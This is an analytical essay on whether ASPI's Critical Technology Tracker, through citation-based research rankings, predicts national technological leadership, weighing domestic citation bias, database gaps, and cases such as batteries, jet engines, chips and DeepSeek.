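
The Strategist wrote in March 2026 that the data on a country's research "points to its future technological level". ASPI does not claim that China already leads the world in AI. Gaida and colleagues write that a full measure of technological power would also include commercialisation, regulation and infrastructure.

This forecast rests on the premises that citations identify good research, that the database contains the research that matters, and that countries that lead in research tend to lead in technology later.

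### Do citations pick out good research?

ASPI's main evidence comes from patents. Gaida and colleagues report that patents cite 80 percent of the papers in the most cited 0.01 percent, 60 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of those in the top 1 percent. Patents almost never cite papers in the less cited half.

These figures match the results of *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, Harhoff and colleagues, 2019), which linked 43 million papers to 4.8 million patent families (groups of patents on the same invention). The study counted only the citations from a paper's first three years, so that a patent's success could not inflate the citation counts of the papers it drew on. The 10% of patents whose scientific sources were cited most received about 10.2 citations each from later US patents, compared with 4.9 for patents with the least cited sources and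 5.1 for patents that cited no papers.

This is good evidence that citations carry information about usefulness, but it applies only loosely to the tracker's AI fields. ASPI counts the top 10 percent of papers, and the share of those cited in patents must be below 40 percent. Poege and colleagues also found a smaller effect on patent value for computer science than for chemistry or physics. The patents were all first filed between 1985 and 2012, before China overtook the United States in machine learning research, so the results cannot show whether highly cited Chinese AI papers lead to patents at the same rate.

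### Citations from home

Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, raised a different objection in Xiaoying You's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (2025), a Nature news report. Counting citations may favour countries with many researchers, because researchers are more likely to cite their compatriots. If a paper needs 20 citations to reach the top 10 percent, a Chinese paper with 8 foreign and 14 domestic citations qualifies, but an equally good Dutch paper with 8 foreign and 4 domestic citations does not.

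Chinese papers get most of their citations from China. According to JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025), Japan's science-policy institute NISTEP found that the domestic share of citations to China's top-10-percent papers rose from 41 to 67 percent in ten years, while the US share fell from 33 to 23 percent. Two-fifths of China's top papers from 2021–2023 got at least 80 percent of their citations from China. These figures cover all of science. Murakami and Igami (2025), writing in a Japanese science-policy journal, conclude that the rise of China and the Global South has changed what the top-10-percent indicator means.

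Citations from a country's own authors distort a ranking only to the extent that their share exceeds the country's share of the world's papers. If authors ignored nationality, a country that wrote a quarter of the world's papers would supply about a quarter of the citations to every country's work, including its own, and no country would gain.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this excess for articles in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They subtracted each country's share of the world's publications from the share of its citations that came from within the country. The expected shares and ratios in the table follow from their figures.

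| Country | Citations from home | Expected from home | Excess, in percentage points | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |

China had the largest excess in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science. When Qiu and colleagues discounted the excess, China fell from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

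Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They randomly reshuffled the citations among some 45 million publications to estimate how many a country's papers would receive from the same country by chance. Chinese papers got more domestic citations than expected, but the ratio of actual to expected domestic citations was fairly low for a major country and had been falling for years. Deng and Ma work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the tracker's top-ranked institution.

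Much of the disagreement may come from dividing a country's actual share by its expected share instead of subtracting the expected share from the actual one. Suppose a country's expected share rises from 10 to 30 percent as it publishes more, and its actual share rises from 40 to 60 percent. The ratio halves from 4 to 2, but the excess stays at 30 points. A large country also cannot reach the ratios that a small one can. If its expected share is 25 percent, its ratio cannot exceed 4, because its actual share cannot exceed 100 percent. Subtraction suits the tracker better because extra citations lift a paper over the threshold.

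Some of the excess may still be deserved. Deng and colleagues point out that when a country leads a field, much of the best work to cite is its own. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

The discount used by Qiu and colleagues leaves China with about 58 percent of its citations and the United States with about 84 percent. By a rough calculation, applying it to the 2019–2023 shares in machine learning would cut China's lead ratio from 2.4 to about 1.6, which is still a comfortable lead. A ratio of 3, the minimum for a high monopoly risk, would fall to about 2.1. In natural language processing, where the two countries were almost level in that period, the discount would probably put the United States back in first place. The tracker counts papers above a threshold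 rather than total citations, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

The discount could also be unfair to China, because foreign researchers seem to neglect Chinese work. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled citations among 95 countries from 2000 to 2022. Other countries cited China less than the model predicted, and cited the United States more. Chinese researchers favoured American papers far more than American researchers favoured Chinese ones. Removing China's extra domestic citations without restoring the missing foreign ones would correct only one of the two biases.

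*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers and found that researchers in China and the United States cite each other less than the two countries' output would predict, and that this shortfall has grown since 2000. The United Kingdom and Germany have moved towards the United States, while India, South Korea and Singapore, among others, have moved towards China.

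Such a split makes a single worldwide threshold harder to interpret, because papers from a faster-growing group collect more citations. Suppose two groups of researchers cite only work from their own group, and each publishes 1,000 papers in the first year. The next year one group publishes 1,000 papers and the other publishes 2,000, and every new paper cites ten papers from the year before. First-year papers in the steady group average 10 citations, and those in the growing group average 20, even if all the papers are equally good. Chinese and American AI researchers still cite each other, so the real effect is weaker, but it favours whichever country's output is growing faster.

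ASPI acknowledges that researchers cite themselves and their compatriots. Its second measure, the H-index, does little to correct for favoring compatriots, because it counts the same domestic citations. Gaida and colleagues list self-citation as a weakness of the H-index, though they say citing one's own work can be legitimate. Publishing a count of only foreign citations alongside the present ranking would be a better check.

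Deng and colleagues also tried to measure originality by checking whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which suggests that the paper has replaced that work. Chinese papers have been catching up on this measure, although later research still displaces them more readily than Western ones.

### What the database leaves out

ASPI's list of accepted records does not include preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal publication. This exclusion matters more in AI than in most fields because developers often describe a new model only in a preprint or a report on their own website. Unless they formally publish that work, it doesn't count toward their country's results, however many researchers cite it. Conference papers count only when Web of Science indexes the conference, so the tracker misses any papers from the main AI conferences that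 Web of Science leaves out.

The choice of database probably does not explain China's first place. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) used OpenAlex, an open database that also includes preprints, and also found that China had the largest share of high-impact AI publications. That share exceeded China's share of all AI publications. According to the study, however, citations measure attention and do not directly measure rigour, novelty or reproducibility.

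Counts of published papers leave out research that organisations keep to themselves, and Gaida and colleagues concede that they cannot estimate the volume or quality of classified research by governments and industry. Published papers can also be a poor guide to what a company can make. Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of mobile network equipment, ranked only 58th in research on advanced radiofrequency communication in 2019–2023, according to Wong Leung and colleagues. They also mention two OpenAI products, GPT-4 and the video generator Sora, alongside their paper counts when discussing American strength in language technology.

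Language is another limit, since 98.7 percent of the papers in the March 2023 edition were in English. Gaida and colleagues reply that researchers send their most important work to prominent international journals, and that Chinese researchers earn large bonuses for publishing in them. That answer is reasonable for universities, but it doesn't apply to companies, which earn more from products than from papers. Leaving out Chinese-language journals understates how much China publishes, while leaving out unpublished company research probably understates American research more than Chinese research, because American companies make the strongest models.

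### From research to technology

ASPI itself warns against treating a research lead as a technological lead. China published 48 percent of high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines in 2018–2022, more than four times the US share, yet reports of unreliable Chinese engines continued. Gaida and colleagues explain that building a reliable engine takes manufacturing skill and tacit knowledge that engine research does not supply. China also relied entirely on American and Swedish companies for the steel in high-performance engine bearings.

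By 2023, China's share had passed 70 percent. David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which helped pay for the tracker, told Nature in late 2025 that Chinese engines "have yet to match the performance, reliability or durability" of leading American and European ones.

Wong Leung and colleagues suggest that China sometimes leads in research because it is behind in the technology and is spending heavily to catch up. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the forecast, because a research lead alone would not show whether a country is strong in the technology or behind in it.

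Electric batteries fit the forecast much better. China's share of high-impact battery research rose from 10 percent in 2003 to 75 percent in 2023, while the US share fell from 30 to 5 percent. In 2022 China made 77 percent of the world's batteries. The Chinese government also reportedly spent US$29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks for electric vehicles between 2009 and 2022, so research was not the only cause of China's manufacturing lead.

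A country can stay ahead in a technology long after its research ranking falls, as has happened with the computer chips on which AI depends. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips but ranked only seventh in chip research in 2019–2023, down from third in 2003–2007. The Netherlands fell from second to 20th, although the Dutch company ASML is still the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The recent rankings badly understate both countries' strength in chips, and the earlier ones would have been a better guide. This supports ASPI's view that research strength comes before technological strength, but with a delay of a decade or more.

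### Was DeepSeek's advance foreseeable?

In January 2025, American technology shares fell after DeepSeek announced a powerful and reportedly inexpensive AI model. ASPI argued in The Strategist that the advance was "foreseeable" from the tracker. ASPI cited China's large lead in machine learning research, the near-tie in natural language processing and the high rank of Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's researchers had studied.

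Five months earlier, Wong Leung and colleagues at ASPI had written that the best language models showed American strength, but that China was trying to catch up and was "clearly making gains". They were right that China was gaining, but they had not said how close Chinese models would come, or by when. They had also noted that Chinese companies played only a small part in high-impact research, whereas DeepSeek was a company whose founder had drawn on staff from his hedge fund. The reported low cost was a large part of the surprise, and counts of papers do not measure cost.

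ASPI could have made a testable prediction, for example that a Chinese developer would come within six months of the best American model by the end of 2025. Without a date and a standard of performance, a research lead is compatible with almost any outcome. If a Chinese company succeeds, people can treat the lead as an early sign of that success, and if Chinese engines remain unreliable, they can say the benefits are late. China had led machine learning research in yearly share since 2017, so the same argument would have worked for a breakthrough in 2019 or 2030.

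DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence for the tracker as a forecasting tool. ASPI could run a much stronger test with data it already has. In 2013–2017 China was ahead in 28 of the 64 technologies then in the tracker. ASPI could ask independent experts which of the 64 China now leads in practice, without telling them the research rankings. If China led in most of the 28 and few of the other 36, that would be strong evidence that the tracker is a leading indicator. Batteries and jet engines alone cannot settle the question, because they are selected examples that point in opposite directions.

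### Papers and models in 2026

In late 2026, the ranking of AI models still differs from the ranking of AI research. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the strongest American models. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, described China's AI output as a "near-peer" achievement.

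One explanation is that a lead in cited papers comes years before a lead in capability. China took the lead in natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots, only in the papers of 2021–2025. In batteries, China pulled far ahead in research from 2013 and dominated production by 2022. If AI follows a similar delay, starting from China's lead in machine learning research in 2017, Chinese models would catch up with American ones in the late 2020s.

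The other explanation is that the tracker doesn't measure what now determines who has the best model. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University in Suzhou, told Nature that the tracker measures academic momentum well but cannot reflect a country's overall capacity for innovation. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and a lot of money. In January 2025, American companies announced Stargate, a joint venture to invest US$500 billion in AI infrastructure.

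A count of papers does not reflect China's trouble getting the best chips. ASML has been unable to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Wong Leung and colleagues judged in 2024 that such controls had worked "to some extent", although the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had managed to make fairly advanced chips by running older machines over the same layer four times.

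Chinese developers also still draw on American technology. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that Chinese AI patents cite American AI patents much more heavily than other Chinese patents do. This could help explain why Chinese developers remain behind, but only by months.

The second explanation fits the present better. China has led machine learning research for nine years without producing the strongest public model, and its shortage of chips could directly explain why. But China could hardly have stayed within months of the leaders without many capable researchers, and that strength did show up in the tracker's data. If Chinese developers overtook American ones while they still had less computing power, research strength would be a much more likely cause. Computing power would be the more likely cause if they caught up only after getting better chips.
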